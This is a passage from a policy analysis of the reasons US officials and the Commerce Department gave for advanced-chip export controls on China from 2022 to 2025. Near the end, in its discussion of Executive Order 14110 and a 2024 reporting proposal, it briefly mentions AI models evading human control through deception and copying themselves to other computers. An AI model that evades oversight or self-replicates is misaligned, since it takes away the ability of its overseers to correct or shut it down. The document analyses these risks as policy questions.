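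Sullivan spoke a week later at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on Renewing American Economic Leadership* (2023), he rejected Beijing's description of the controls as a "technology blockade". He said they would "remain narrowly focused on technology that could tilt the military balance" and noted that US-China trade had set a record the year before. He did not repeat the earlier language about the US lead. Someone who heard only this speech might have thought that the controls covered little beyond weapons technology.

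The claim that the controls were not meant to wreck China's economy is compatible with Sullivan's aim of keeping the largest possible lead in chips, since a country can grow well without the most advanced processors. Yellen's claim that they were not meant to stifle China's *technological* modernization is much harder to reconcile with that aim, because a government that wants the largest possible lead in a technology has to want its rival to advance slowly in it. Perhaps Yellen meant China's modernization as a whole, or perhaps she was speaking for a department that cared more about good relations with Beijing. It is unclear from her text which explanation is right.

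Sullivan had also made the separation between economics and security harder to defend. In September 2022 he said that preserving America's edge in science and technology was both a domestic issue and a national security issue. At Brookings he explained the controls near the end of a long argument for rebuilding American industry, which described dependence on foreign chip factories as an economic risk as well as a security weakness. If an edge in chips serves both purposes, an official who restricts a rival's chips for security reasons knows that doing so also serves the economic one.

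Gina Raimondo, who was responsible for BIS as Commerce Secretary, made both conciliatory and confrontational public statements about the controls. In October 2023, when BIS revised the rule, Fortune (2023) reported that she had said the limits were not designed to impair China's economic growth. Martin (2023) reported for Bloomberg that in December she told the Reagan National Defense Forum, a yearly gathering of defence officials and executives in California: "We cannot let China get these chips. Period." The Taipei Times (2023), which gave military use as the reason for the October limits, reported that she called China "the biggest threat we've ever had".

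Raimondo's most revealing remark was about Nvidia, which had twice redesigned its chips to fall just below the American thresholds. She said that if a company redesigned a chip in a way that "enables them to do AI", she would control it "the very next day". The remark, as quoted in Fierce Sensors' *Raimondo calls out Nvidia, others that sell AI chips to China*, did not specify what kind of AI or whose. Kendler had declined to define AI in 2022, but Raimondo said plainly what she wanted the chip thresholds to catch. Breaking Defense's *'Game on'* (2023) summarized her speech as a call to prevent China from outpacing the United States in technologies like AI, which was also Sullivan's aim.

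A year later Raimondo sounded far less confident. In December 2024, weeks before leaving office, she told the Wall Street Journal that export controls were "speed bumps" and that trying to hold China back was "a fool's errand". Asia Times reported that she thought the $52.7 billion CHIPS and Science Act, which subsidises American chip production and research, mattered more. She doubted how much controls could achieve, but she still wanted to "beat China" by staying ahead, and by then preferred to do it through faster American progress.

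### The containment charge and the officials' reply

The Chinese government said from the start that the security reasons were a pretext. Nellis and colleagues reported that a foreign ministry spokesperson, Mao Ning, accused the United States of abusing trade measures to preserve its "technological hegemony". The Chinese embassy in Washington told the Times that America hoped to keep China and other developing countries at the lower end of the industrial chain forever. After Raimondo's speech at the Reagan forum, another Chinese spokesperson complained of "conflicting statements from US officials" and asked Washington to stop saying one thing and doing another, according to Asia Financial. The complaint about conflicting statements was fair, though China had an obvious interest in making all these accusations.

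Many American specialists also read the policy as containment. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in The China Project's *New U.S. chip rules* (2022) that the United States had "essentially declared war" on China's ability to use high-performance computing for economic and security gains. The law firm Covington & Burling did not object to the policy, but its *US Imposes Additional Export Controls Restrictions on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing* (2022) also described the rules as a "new approach to technology containment" that Sullivan had previewed in September.

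Allen's reading is particularly useful because he supported the controls. He wrote at CSIS that the United States had begun "actively strangling large segments of the Chinese technology industry", with "an intent to kill". He identified chokeholds on AI chips, the software for designing them, the equipment for making them, and the parts for building that equipment. Each one closes a way around the one before. If BIS had blocked only Nvidia's chips, Chinese customers would have turned to Chinese designers, giving them the sales they needed to catch up. Allen thought officials had foreseen this and restricted design and manufacturing as well, intending to damage China's chip industry.

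But Allen also rejected the stronger charge. He said the United States had intended its controls on Russia to cause a recession and inflation, while those on China hit a limited set of targets. He also gave evidence of diversion, which BIS had mostly left out of its preamble. After the United States cut off the National University of Defense Technology from Intel's high-end Xeon processors in 2015, shell companies bought the banned chips for the university, which then built leading supercomputers with them. If that case is typical, it supports BIS's argument for covering civilian buyers too.

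Officials gave much the same reply, but without the example. At the CNAS event, Jon Bateman of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told Estevez that even if the goal was military, the damage to China's economy was foreseeable and might exceed the damage to its armed forces. He asked whether BIS weighed that. Estevez said it could be a consideration but that national security would override it. He added that the rule covered only the highest-end chips, which might go into the best sensors and precision weapons, and that China could still make chips for car airbags.

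His other answers that day support this. He said that nobody had ever told him to balance security against trade, and that he did not consult his trade counterpart at Commerce when he planned a control. If so, BIS did not set out to damage China's civilian economy, but it gave little weight to that damage. Such indifference is different from an economic motive, though the effect on a Chinese AI company would be nearly the same.

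Estevez was less consistent about what would end the controls. At first he said his review of China policy would finish "when the Chinese change their behavior". When Brendan Bordelon of Politico later asked whether the real point was to maximise pain, Estevez replied that his job was to protect technology, not to change China's behaviour. He then gave a long list of Chinese conduct, from threatening neighbours to stealing intellectual property, much of which has nothing to do with chips. He did not give conditions for lifting the controls, which would have helped to rebut the containment charge, since a policy of containment would not need any.

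Yellen and Raimondo could also point to the cost to American companies as evidence. Yellen said the administration would protect security even when doing so hurt American economic interests. At the Reagan forum, Raimondo told chip executives who were unhappy about lost revenue, "Such is life", according to Fox Business' *Commerce secretary to crack down on Nvidia AI chips*. Commercial protection would normally help the companies it protects. But this evidence only rules out a policy of selling more American chips. A government that wants to hold back a rival may well accept losses at home if the rival loses more.

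Some Americans wanted containment and did not believe they were getting it. Oren Cass, who runs the conservative think tank American Compass, complained that Sullivan's Brookings speech treated China too narrowly, as a matter of national security. Cass wanted the US and Chinese economies to separate. He probably would not have complained if he had thought the security language was a disguise for containment.

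The containment charge is therefore partly right. The evidence supports the claim that officials wanted to hold back China's advanced chip and AI industries, including civilian companies, and Sullivan and Raimondo said so. It doesn't support the claim that officials wanted to hold back China's economy as a whole, and record trade between the two countries counts against that claim. Officials may still have had a military reason for holding back the chip and AI industries, and critics who say otherwise have to rely on inference.

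### Where officials spoke about AI risk

In 2022 officials talked about leading in AI, not about AI safety. In the September speech, Sullivan named AI as a source of scientific discovery, economic growth and military modernization. At CNAS, Estevez mentioned China's use of AI to repress its own population, and said he would bet on future controls in fields such as quantum computing, biotechnology and AI software. Neither man suggested that an AI system might be dangerous in American hands. At Brookings, Sullivan referred to AI twice, once as a technology that chips make possible and once as a force changing the world economy.

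Sullivan's Georgetown speech comes a little closer to linking the chip controls to AI safety. He divided the world's problems into competition between major powers and shared challenges that no country can solve alone. He mentioned "emerging technology" among the shared challenges, next to climate and disease, but did not elaborate. He discussed the chip controls entirely as part of the competition. If he thought of them as protection against unsafe AI, he could have said so when he discussed shared challenges, but he did not.

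AI risk became a major subject for the administration in 2023, after the success of ChatGPT. In July the White House obtained voluntary commitments from seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, to test their models for serious dangers before release. In early November the British government held a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, where the United States, China and more than two dozen other governments signed a declaration that covered deliberate misuse and the possibility that people might lose control of advanced systems. Around the same time, Commerce set up the US AI Safety Institute to study and test such systems.

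Raimondo was thus in charge of both efforts, the institute through her department's standards agency and the chip controls through BIS. China's place in the two was very different. It took part in the Bletchley summit two weeks after BIS had tightened the chip rules against it. A month after the summit, at the Reagan forum, Raimondo explained the chip rules as a response to the threat from China. The two efforts were not completely separate, since BIS officials had begun to mention frontier AI by then, as Kendler did in a briefing that November. But the commitments and the summit mainly concerned what developers should do with their own models, while the controls concerned who could buy the hardware.

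The two subjects appeared together in October 2024, when President Biden issued a National Security Memorandum on AI, a directive to defence and intelligence agencies. Sullivan launched it with a speech at the National Defense University, *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan on AI and National Security* (2024), in which he called it the country's first strategy for "harnessing the power and managing the risks of AI" for national security. In the memorandum, Biden directed the AI Safety Institute to test whether frontier models could assist cyberattacks, speed up work on biological and chemical weapons, and carry out malicious acts on their own. The developers of those models were largely American, so this part of the memorandum does express AI safety concern as defined here.

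In the passage that the Boston Global Forum (2024) reproduced, Sullivan said that advanced AI requires large numbers of advanced chips and a great deal of electricity, then described progress in supplying them. The forum summarized the point of the passage as maintaining America's lead in AI. The memorandum likewise called for more secure and more varied chip supply chains. This part of the strategy treated chips as something the United States needed more of for its own AI, and relied on testing models to address the risks.

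Sullivan did not argue, in September 2022 or at Brookings, that a large lead would let the US slow down and test its AI systems. An official worried about AI safety could support the policy he announced in 2022 for that reason, since a country that is barely ahead may feel that it cannot slow down. But the reasons Sullivan did give are enough to explain the policy.

### What Sullivan and Buchanan said after leaving office

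Former officials no longer have to clear their words with the White House or worry about how Beijing will react, so their later accounts might be franker. Sullivan talked at length about AI in *Jake Sullivan on Navigating AI Uncertainty and Managing Competition with China*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. When the host asked how soon he expected very powerful AI, Sullivan said that transformative AI within a couple of years was a possibility to take very seriously. He said that he had done so as National Security Advisor and that governments had to plan on that basis.

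This is a stronger statement about AI than any in Sullivan's 2022 speeches. It fits Allen's view, written within days of the rule, that the administration believed "the hype about the transformative potential of AI". But Sullivan was in office for four years, and his remark doesn't show what he thought in October 2022, before ChatGPT was released. Someone can also believe that AI will soon be very powerful without believing it will be unsafe. Even a person who expected American systems to work perfectly would then have a good reason to want a lead.

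Ben Buchanan, the former White House special adviser on AI, spoke to the journalist Ezra Klein in March 2025. He expected AI that matched human abilities to bring great economic, military and intelligence advantages, and thought keeping the US lead was fundamental to national security. He also recalled President Kennedy's 1962 argument that America could help decide whether space became peaceful or dangerous only if it was ahead. Buchanan came closer to a safety reason than Sullivan had, because he valued the lead partly for the influence it would give the United States over how AI turned out. But his reason still depended on which country was ahead, and Kennedy had been worried about a rival.

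## How did frontier AI become a stated reason in 2023 and 2024?

BIS first gave frontier AI as a reason for the chip controls in October 2023. In the preamble to its revised chip rule, it singled out large AI models because they could help China design and use weapons. Three weeks later Kendler described a danger that future models would pose no matter how far ahead the United States was. By December 2024 BIS was writing much less about such models, but it had added the concern that AI could help non-experts develop weapons of mass destruction.

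### Large models as a reason for the chip rule

BIS gave the new reason in the preamble, where it explained why it was expanding the controls. It wrote that "large dual-use AI foundation models with capabilities of concern" were "particularly problematic", because using them could improve the design and execution of WMD and advanced conventional weapons. A foundation model, such as those behind ChatGPT, is a large model that developers can adapt to many tasks. BIS gave these models as an example of "advanced or frontier AI capabilities".

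BIS had also learned that some chips just outside the 2022 controls could train AI models almost as well as the restricted ones. It feared that companies would use them to train the frontier models with "the most significant potential for advanced warfare applications". It named eight such applications:

- unmanned intelligent combat systems
- better awareness of the battlefield, and better decisions on it
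- multidomain operations, which combine forces on land, at sea, in the air, in space and in cyberspace
- automatic target recognition
- autopiloting
- "missile fusion", which BIS did not explain (it probably means combining data from several sensors to guide a missile)
- precise guidance for hypersonic platforms
- cyber attacks

Much of this list fits frontier models poorly. Frontier models run in data centres, while the software that recognises a target or steers a missile is usually small, specialised and built into the weapon. A large model might still help engineers write that software. Cyber attacks and battlefield decisions are better examples, because a hacker or commander could use the large model directly.

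BIS cited the intelligence community's February 2023 threat assessment to support its claims that China aims to surpass the military capability of the United States and its allies, and that it is rapidly improving its AI. BIS cited no test, study or incident to support its claim that large models help people design weapons.

BIS did not define "capabilities of concern" either. It came closest in a question to the public, where it suggested identifying such models by their number of parameters (the weights), the computing power used to train them, or the amount of training data. All three measure size, which a regulator can find out before the model is trained, whereas its abilities only become clear in testing. But a size limit also covers harmless large models.

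The rule is unevenly drafted. BIS introduced the frontier passage with "As noted earlier in the rule", which seems to refer to the opening pages, but there BIS had mentioned only "advanced AI models". Someone may have added the word "frontier" late. In the same pages, BIS wrote that advanced chips are critical for "preventing or limiting" the development of WMD, when it plainly meant that controls on the chips are. Still, the frontier passage carries more weight than anything in the 2022 preamble, because this rule, unlike the 2022 rule, counted as "significant" and so needed White House review.

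### From chip to weapon in 2022 and 2023

The argument of 2023 has a step that the argument of 2022 lacked.

| Step | October 2022 | October 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| What the chips make possible | Supercomputers and other systems that process and analyse data, sometimes with AI | The training of large, general-purpose AI models |
| How this leads to better weapons | Weapons designers run their calculations on the computers | The trained models help people to design and use weapons |
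| How it helps the armed forces | China "uses" advanced computing for planning, logistics, radar and jamming | Models "can improve" military decisions and planning, and could serve the eight warfare applications |
| What China wants | To modernize its military and to lead the world in AI by 2030 | To surpass the military capability of the United States and its allies |
| What BIS set out to block | Supplies of the fastest chips to China | Also slightly weaker chips that can train such models, and supplies to Chinese companies abroad |

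In the first version, a weapons laboratory needs access to the computer because the computer is the tool. In the second, the tool is a trained model that the computer produces. The model is a set of files that a private company could copy for the army in an afternoon, and the army would need far fewer chips to run it than the company needed to train it. It therefore matters much less whether the chips themselves ever reach a military site.

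This gave BIS a better argument for restricting civilian companies. In 2022 it had relied on the risk that they would pass chips to the military, without naming a case in which this had happened. The new argument also explains why BIS worried about Chinese data centres abroad. Press reports had described Chinese companies buying controlled chips through foreign subsidiaries and running data centres outside China. A company could train a model at such a data centre in Malaysia and send it to Beijing without moving the chips.

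The drawback of the 2023 argument is that it depends more on prediction. BIS mostly described what models could do if China built them, whereas in 2022 it had described what China was already doing with its computers, though without giving sources.

### BIS's answers to comments on the 2022 rule

BIS received 43 comments on the 2022 rule and answered many of them in the new preamble, filling some gaps in its earlier argument. One commenter said China's military systems mostly use older chips, so the controls would have little effect. BIS accepted that some Chinese weapons may not need the most advanced chips, but replied that hypersonic missiles do, as do the supercomputers that help design WMD and other advanced weapons. It gave no evidence for this. The commenter had also mentioned AI-driven systems, but BIS did not mention AI models in its reply.

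On human rights, BIS cited its 2019 decision to add Xinjiang's public security bureau and eighteen bureaus under it to the Entity List for their part in mass detention and high-technology surveillance. It had failed to use this kind of evidence a year earlier.

Another commenter quoted Sullivan's aim of keeping "as large a lead as possible" and warned that acting without allies would undermine it. BIS answered that the 2022 controls were consistent with the policy Sullivan had described. This answer, published in a preamble, linked the controls to his speech more directly than anything in the 2022 rule. But BIS attributed the controls to the speed of technological advances that could serve "the most sensitive national security activities" and human rights violations, rather than to the goal of keeping a lead.

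BIS also gave two accounts of why it had acted in 2022. Replying to a commenter worried about free trade, it cited China's weapons programmes and military uses of advanced computers, "among other things", but did not mention AI or surveillance. But in the opening pages, it wrote that the controlled chips were critical partly because of their use in AI, and that advanced AI models could improve weapons and surveillance systems. The first account is closer to the 2022 text. In the second, BIS seems to have attributed its newer concern about advanced AI models to the older rule.

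BIS's reply to one supportive comment is weak evidence of what it thought about AI, though it could be read as a statement about AI safety. The commenter supported the controls because unmonitored AI and supercomputers might "fall into the wrong hands and become a threat to the world at large", and the full reply was "BIS agrees." Read literally, this covers misuse by anyone. But the same commenter had praised the rule for addressing military use, and an agency has little reason to quibble with a supporter.

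### What officials told the press

Raimondo was more direct than the preamble. On October 16, the day before BIS released the rules, she told reporters that the updates were "specifically designed to control access to computing power" and that this would significantly slow China's development of "next generation frontier" AI, according to Export Compliance Daily's *New China Chip Controls Designed to Target Loopholes, Will Be Continually Updated*. As reported, she did not limit this to military AI. Later in the call, she said the controls should restrict only exports with "clear" implications for national security or human rights, so she apparently thought frontier AI as a whole had such implications.

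The next day's press release, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023), does not mention frontier models. Raimondo said in it that the controls kept a "clear focus on military applications". To explain its concern about AI, BIS cited the same military uses as in 2022, along with facial recognition systems that support human rights abuses. Kendler described advanced computing and AI as "force multipliers" that could serve humanitarian good as well as repression.

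So anyone who read only the release would have thought the reasons hadn't changed. BIS may have wanted to present the package as an update, or its press office may have found "frontier AI" too obscure for a general audience.

### Kendler's two aims

Kendler explained the rules at greater length in a public briefing on November 6. The trade newsletter WTTL published her remarks, edited for brevity and with some transcription errors, so the wording is not always reliable. She began with China's military modernization and repeated much of the preamble. She then said that frontier AI had advanced massively, and that experts from civil society, industry and government had been working to understand which technologies the United States needed to restrict.

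She named two aims for these restrictions. One was to keep China from obtaining the "dangerous absolute capabilities" that she thought "could emerge" from later generations of AI. The other was "to maintain a relative AI advantage over China" for military and national security purposes.

An absolute capability is something a model can do, regardless of what other models can do. A Chinese model that could guide a competent chemist through making a nerve agent would be dangerous even if American companies had a far better model, because the better model would not stop the chemist. A relative advantage depends on the gap between the two countries. If both armies use AI to plan air operations, the side with the better plans has the advantage, and the Americans might tolerate a Chinese system as good as their own was two years earlier.

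The two aims can lead to different policies. The United States could keep a relative advantage by improving its own models faster, without restricting China at all. But this would not stop China from developing a dangerous capability, and might help it do so sooner if Chinese developers learned from American work. Developers also keep finding ways to reach a given level of capability with less computing power, so BIS would have to tighten its limits over time to keep China below an absolute level. A policy based only on the gap could instead return to the old sliding scale.

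The first aim comes closer to an AI safety concern than anything officials said about the chip rules in 2022. Kendler described a danger from what a model can do, and she expected it from models that did not exist yet. AI researchers also use her word "emerge" for abilities that appear as models grow, sometimes without their developers planning them. An official who thinks of AI this way has to accept that an American model could develop the same abilities.

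But Kendler spoke only of China's access to dangerous capabilities. She did not say that the same capabilities would be a problem in an American company's model, or give any reason to restrict that company. Her example of a capability of concern was "weapons modeling", which a person does on purpose, and she did not suggest that a model might act against its developers' intentions. Her first aim is therefore best described as preventing a rival's misuse of AI, based on a view of the technology that many people worried about AI safety share.

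Kendler then said that "our policy intent has not changed at all". She said the intent was still to stop China from getting or making the most advanced chips with direct uses in AI for advanced weapons, malicious cyber activity and other military and intelligence purposes. This can be reconciled with the new language in at least two ways. Officials may already have been worried about very capable models in October 2022 and said so only later. That would fit BIS's press release that month, which singled out chips for their importance to AI. Or they may have seen frontier models as the latest means to the military ends they had always opposed. The second reading requires less guesswork, since every use Kendler named when she restated the intent was a military, cyber or intelligence one.

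Her second aim had changed a little, at least in wording. In October 2022 she had said that the United States should no longer settle for a "relative" advantage and should keep the largest lead it could, but now a relative advantage was the goal. She may have been using the word more loosely. But Yellen and Sullivan had spent much of 2023 denying that the controls were meant to hold back China's economy, and "a relative AI advantage" for military purposes is easier to defend than the largest possible lead.

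It is also unclear how much credit Kendler was giving the outside experts. She said that they had been working on what to restrict, but she did not say that BIS had adopted anyone's proposal. Her remark also does not show whether safety researchers supplied any of the wording.

### What BIS asked the public

In the October 2023 chip rule, BIS asked for comments on several measures it had not yet taken. Two requests concerned large AI models, and they reveal more about BIS's concerns than some of the formal reasons do.

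The first concerned cloud customers. A commenter had pointed out that Chinese users could get round the 2022 controls by renting computing power in other countries, possibly including the United States. BIS said it shared the concern and asked what further rules might address customers who use rented computers to develop large dual-use foundation models. It also asked how a cloud company could identify such customers, and how to address the problem with minimal change to the companies' business processes.

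The question refers only to "customers", not Chinese customers, so as worded it would cover a start-up in Texas. BIS almost certainly had Chinese customers in mind, because it had introduced the subject as a way for China to undermine the controls. Kendler said the request was unrelated to the reporting on large training runs required by President Biden's executive order on AI, issued a week earlier. Both, however, concerned frontier model developers' use of chips through the cloud.

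The second request was for technical means to stop chips from training models of concern. BIS offered to exempt chips from the controls if their makers could prevent buyers from combining them in large numbers, and it outlined one possible design:

1. The manufacturer sells chips as a closed set, with up to 256 AI chips, for example, that can communicate with one another at high speed.
2. Each device in the set holds a secret key in a tamper-proof part of its hardware and uses it to sign messages to the others, so that they can confirm that it belongs.
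3. The set can exchange data with the outside world at no more than 1 gigabyte per second in at least one direction.

The last restriction is the main obstacle to training a large model across many sets of chips. To train one model on many chips, developers have to keep sending updated weights or similar data between them. A model with 100 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 200 gigabytes. Sending one full copy out of the set would take more than three minutes at 1 gigabyte per second, but less than a second at 600 gigabytes per second, the speed BIS had used as a threshold in 2022. Training can require many thousands of such exchanges, so a buyer could not easily join a hundred closed sets into one large machine. A training method that needed fewer exchanges would weaken the limit, which matters because BIS asked specifically for designs that would be difficult to circumvent.

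Kendler described the goal as "hard limits on the number of chips in a network", a phrase BIS had not used in its request. She explained that the existing controls limited what a single chip could do, but that a buyer could get the same capabilities by networking many weaker chips.

BIS said that such a design would still allow "AI training capabilities at a small or medium scale". With 256 advanced chips, an army could train systems to recognise targets or jam radar, and BIS had given both uses as reasons for the controls. Yet it was willing to consider allowing exports of sets that size if nobody could use them to train a very large model. This is the best evidence in the rule that BIS had come to see large models as a danger distinct from the ordinary military uses of chips.

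This evidence is limited because the exemption would have removed only the controls that depend on a chip's specifications. BIS could still have required a licence for a sale to a known military customer. BIS had also only asked for comments on the exemption. In December 2024, more than a year later, it had published no response and wrote that it was still reviewing the comments on its 2023 rules.

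BIS was still looking for a way to separate civilian from government users. It also asked how to narrow its control on supercomputers to cover machines that support foreign government agencies but not data centres "strictly involved in the commercial sector". BIS proposed no such distinction for chips that can train large models. By the reasoning of the frontier passage, the distinction would not have helped much there, because a commercial data centre can train a model for the army as well as a military data centre can.

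### The companion rule on chipmaking equipment

On the same day, BIS issued a second rule, *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2023), on the machines that make advanced chips. Its reasons were closer to those of 2022. BIS said that it was restricting China's military modernization and "degrading its ability to violate human rights". It described the chips and equipment as critical for weapons of mass destruction and for "concerning emerging technologies", including "advanced AI systems", autonomous weapons, cyberweapons, hypersonics and surveillance.

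That list names AI itself as a threat, but BIS did not explain what made an advanced AI system concerning. Elsewhere in the rule, it repeated its 2022 explanation that AI improves military planning and can help with radar and jamming. It did not mention frontier or foundation models in its reasons. The rule may differ from the chip rule because of its subject. A machine that deposits metal on silicon is several steps removed from a trained model, and most of its uses have nothing to do with large models. Different people may also have drafted the two rules.

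BIS was more specific about war, writing that China wanted a military by 2027 that could deter the United States from intervening in a crisis over Taiwan, and that advanced memory chips would support the analysis and autonomy essential to "the twenty-first century battlefield". This military scenario is clearer than any in the chip rule, and it depends entirely on who the adversary is.

BIS also overstated its case. It wrote that China "has stated" that it would use these technologies in its next generation of military capabilities and for activities "contrary to democratic values". No government is likely to have announced the second purpose. When BIS summarised the equipment rule fourteen months later, it made a different and more cautious claim, that China's "statements and activities suggest" it would use its new military capabilities against American and allied security interests.

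### Memory, equipment and listed companies in December 2024

In December 2024 BIS issued another set of rules, and its argument no longer centred on AI. BIS began the main rule by describing the efforts of China's leaders to build an "independent and controllable" chip industry that would not need foreign suppliers. It wrote that Chinese state media had called chips the "main battlefield" of military-civil fusion, through which the Communist Party hoped to have a world-class military by 2049. BIS said controls on chipmaking equipment were central to countering this. It added that China's approach would harm the technological leadership of the United States and its allies, which was closer to Sullivan's language than anything in the 2022 preamble.

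AI was the main reason for only one part of the rule, a new control on high-bandwidth memory. This kind of memory consists of memory chips stacked on top of one another and placed close to the processor, so that it can supply data quickly enough to keep an AI chip busy. BIS wrote that advanced AI models and supercomputers need it, and gave four dangers that they could bring:

- advanced military and intelligence applications
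- lower "barriers to entry for non-experts to develop WMD"
- powerful offensive cyber operations
- mass surveillance that leads to human rights abuses

The second danger, that a model could help non-experts build weapons, was new. In 2022 and 2023 BIS worried about a state improving weapons that its own scientists already knew how to build. China has had nuclear weapons since the 1960s and does not lack experts. A model that helps non-experts is dangerous mainly when a small group or a single person uses it, and an American model would be just as dangerous. The description of this danger closely follows part of the definition of a dual-use foundation model in Biden's executive order, which applied to American developers.

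BIS did not say who the non-experts were or how they would get access to a Chinese model. It may have been thinking of models that Chinese companies release for anyone to download, which terrorists anywhere could use. That would be a good reason for concern even if the Chinese government had no wish to misuse the models. But the legal grounds that BIS gave directly afterwards do not fit this danger well. They were the policy of restricting goods that contribute significantly to another country's "military potential" and the foreign policy aim of protecting human rights.

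BIS gave the frontier AI reason less space in 2024 than in 2023, and changed its content. In October 2023, it made large models a reason for the whole chip rule and repeated the point in its questions to the public. In December 2024, it spent one sentence on the dangers of AI when explaining the memory control, and referred to "advanced" models instead of frontier ones. It also summarised the 2023 chip rule, mentioning AI applications and circumvention but not the danger from large models. Yet its phrase about non-experts came closer to an AI safety concern than the longer 2023 passage had.

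BIS added 140 organisations to the Entity List at the same time. The law firm Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Strengthens Export Controls Through New Interim Rules* summarised the purpose of the whole package as impairing China's ability to produce chips for advanced weapons, AI and advanced computing with significant military uses. The reasons for the listings, which appear in BIS's *Additions and Modifications to the Entity List* (2024), were narrower. A passage quoted in Torres Trade Law's *New Rules Further Restrict China's Access to Semiconductor Technology* refers to support for China's military-civil fusion strategy. A listing needs specific facts, which a general worry about what future AI models might do would not have supplied.

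## Did any BIS rule give AI safety as a reason?

BIS did give AI safety as a reason, but mainly outside the chip rules aimed at China. In September 2024, it proposed collecting safety test results from American AI developers, partly because unreliable models could cause dangerous accidents. In the AI diffusion rule of January 2025, it wanted to stop terrorists and other malicious users from obtaining the most advanced models, including American ones. BIS did not argue in either document that people might lose control of an AI system, although President Biden had named this risk in an executive order that both documents cite.

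### The definition in Executive Order 14110

Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, on October 30, 2023, thirteen days after BIS released its revised chip rules. The order covered subjects from consumer fraud to biological weapons. It gave the Commerce Department much of the work on the largest models, which Biden called "dual-use foundation models".

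Under the order's definition, such a model has at least tens of billions of parameters, has learned from broad data and is useful in many contexts. It also performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy, or public health and safety. Biden gave three examples of how it might do so:

- making it substantially easier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
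- enabling powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting weaknesses in software
- "permitting the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation"

The first two are misuse risks, because they normally involve a person who wants to build a weapon or attack a network. The third is loss of control, although the wording could also cover a company that uses a deceptive model to fool its inspectors. In a 2024 report on open models, the NTIA, a Commerce Department agency that advises the President on telecommunications, interpreted the third example as the "as-yet speculative" risk that AI systems themselves will evade human control.

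In a comment published by CNAS (2023) three days after the order, Scharre called all three risks, not just the third, "somewhat speculative", but added that the best models already showed early signs of the relevant abilities.

The three examples apply no matter who built the model, whether in California or Beijing, and a model meets the definition even if its developer has added safeguards against these uses. This is an AI safety concern in the full sense. After October 2023, officials who wanted to mention loss of control in a rule could quote the President.

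### The reporting proposal of September 2024

Biden told Commerce to make developers of these models report to the government. BIS published its plan for doing so in the Federal Register (2024) on September 11, 2024. The proposal covered American companies and anyone located in the United States. They would have had to notify BIS every quarter if they were doing either of the following, or planned to within six months:

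- training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, the individual arithmetic steps of the training
- acquiring or building a cluster of machines that can perform more than 10²⁰ operations per second for AI training, with links between them faster than 300 gigabits per second

Reaching the second threshold takes roughly 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips working with 16-bit numbers. At its theoretical maximum speed, such a cluster would perform 10²⁶ operations in about eleven and a half days. Real training takes longer, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data. BIS estimated that no more than 15 companies exceeded the thresholds.

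After a company notified BIS, the agency would have sent it questions to answer within 30 days. The questions would have covered how the company protected its training runs, who held the model's weights and how the company secured them, and the results of any red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model fail or behave harmfully. The company would also have had to describe what it had done to meet its safety objectives.

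BIS was interested in four subjects of testing, all taken from the order: helping non-state actors with biological weapons, discovering software vulnerabilities, using software to influence real or virtual events, and "the possibility for self-replication or propagation". The last refers to a model that can copy itself to other computers, which researchers study because people might be unable to shut it down.

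The proposal rested on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the President collect information from companies to find out whether American industry can support the national defence. BIS therefore had to explain why the armed forces and their suppliers needed to know about safety tests. It gave these reasons in the Federal Register:

1. Makers of aircraft, missile launchers, satellites and security software already use AI. They will need the largest models to stay competitive, so the government has to know who is developing them and whether to encourage more.
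2. Products that contain these models may behave unpredictably, "potentially resulting in dangerous accidents". In defence work an accident could injure or kill people, so the government needs to know how developers train and test their models.
3. Hostile actors could disable or manipulate a model, so the government needs to know how well developers protect it.
4. Foreign adversaries or non-state actors could use such models to develop weapons, so the government needs to know which dangerous abilities developers have found.

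The second is clearly a safety reason, because BIS describes accidents involving American models in which nobody intends harm. BIS had given no similar reason in the chip rules. The wording about accidents also seems to be BIS's own, because Biden's instructions for the reports mention only "safe, reliable, and effective AI".

This reason is still narrow. BIS was worried about a faulty product, such as a guidance system that fails in unfamiliar conditions, which is a smaller problem than a system that resists correction. It mentioned self-replication only under the fourth reason, which is a poor fit because a model that copies itself could be dangerous even if no adversary was involved. Evasion of human control appears only in the definition, which BIS copied almost word for word from the order. BIS would have collected some information about loss of control without giving loss of control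 as a reason.

The proposal would not have let BIS stop a training run or make a developer fix a dangerous model. BIS had already surveyed the leading companies once, in January 2024, and the rule would have made such reports routine. BIS had not issued a final rule when President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Executive Order 14409, issued in 2026, sets some similar tasks but aims for voluntary oversight of advanced models.

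### The proposal on foreign cloud customers

In the same section of the 2023 order, Biden told Commerce to find out which foreigners were training large models on rented American computers. In January 2024, BIS proposed a rule that would have required American cloud providers and their foreign resellers to verify customers' identities, much as banks do. Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements* explained that providers would also have had to report any foreign customer's transaction that they knew could result in the training of a large model with abilities useful for "malicious cyber-enabled activity".

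The stated reasons were all about foreign attackers. Estevez said in the Bureau of Industry and Security press release the aim was to stop foreign malicious cyber actors from "using our own cloud infrastructure to undermine our national security interests". Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Proposes Rulemaking on Infrastructure as a Service, Artificial Intelligence* likewise described the risk as foreign malicious actors harming American infrastructure or security.

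The proposal could have covered far more than models for hacking. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* warned that its definition might include every sufficiently large model, with the Commerce Secretary deciding later what counted as large. Biden's White House order had set a default of 10²⁶ operations on a cluster of a certain capacity. He used the same threshold for reports from American developers. The government thus linked models of that size to the risk of accidents, biological weapons and self-replication when American companies reported them, but to the risk of cyberattacks when foreigners trained them on rented clusters.

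The difference came from the law. For the cloud proposal, Biden relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a President restrict dealings with foreigners after declaring a national emergency. President Obama had declared the emergency in 2015 over malicious cyber activity, and the risk of a model deceiving its own developers would have had little to do with that.

### Whom the AI diffusion rule would have restricted

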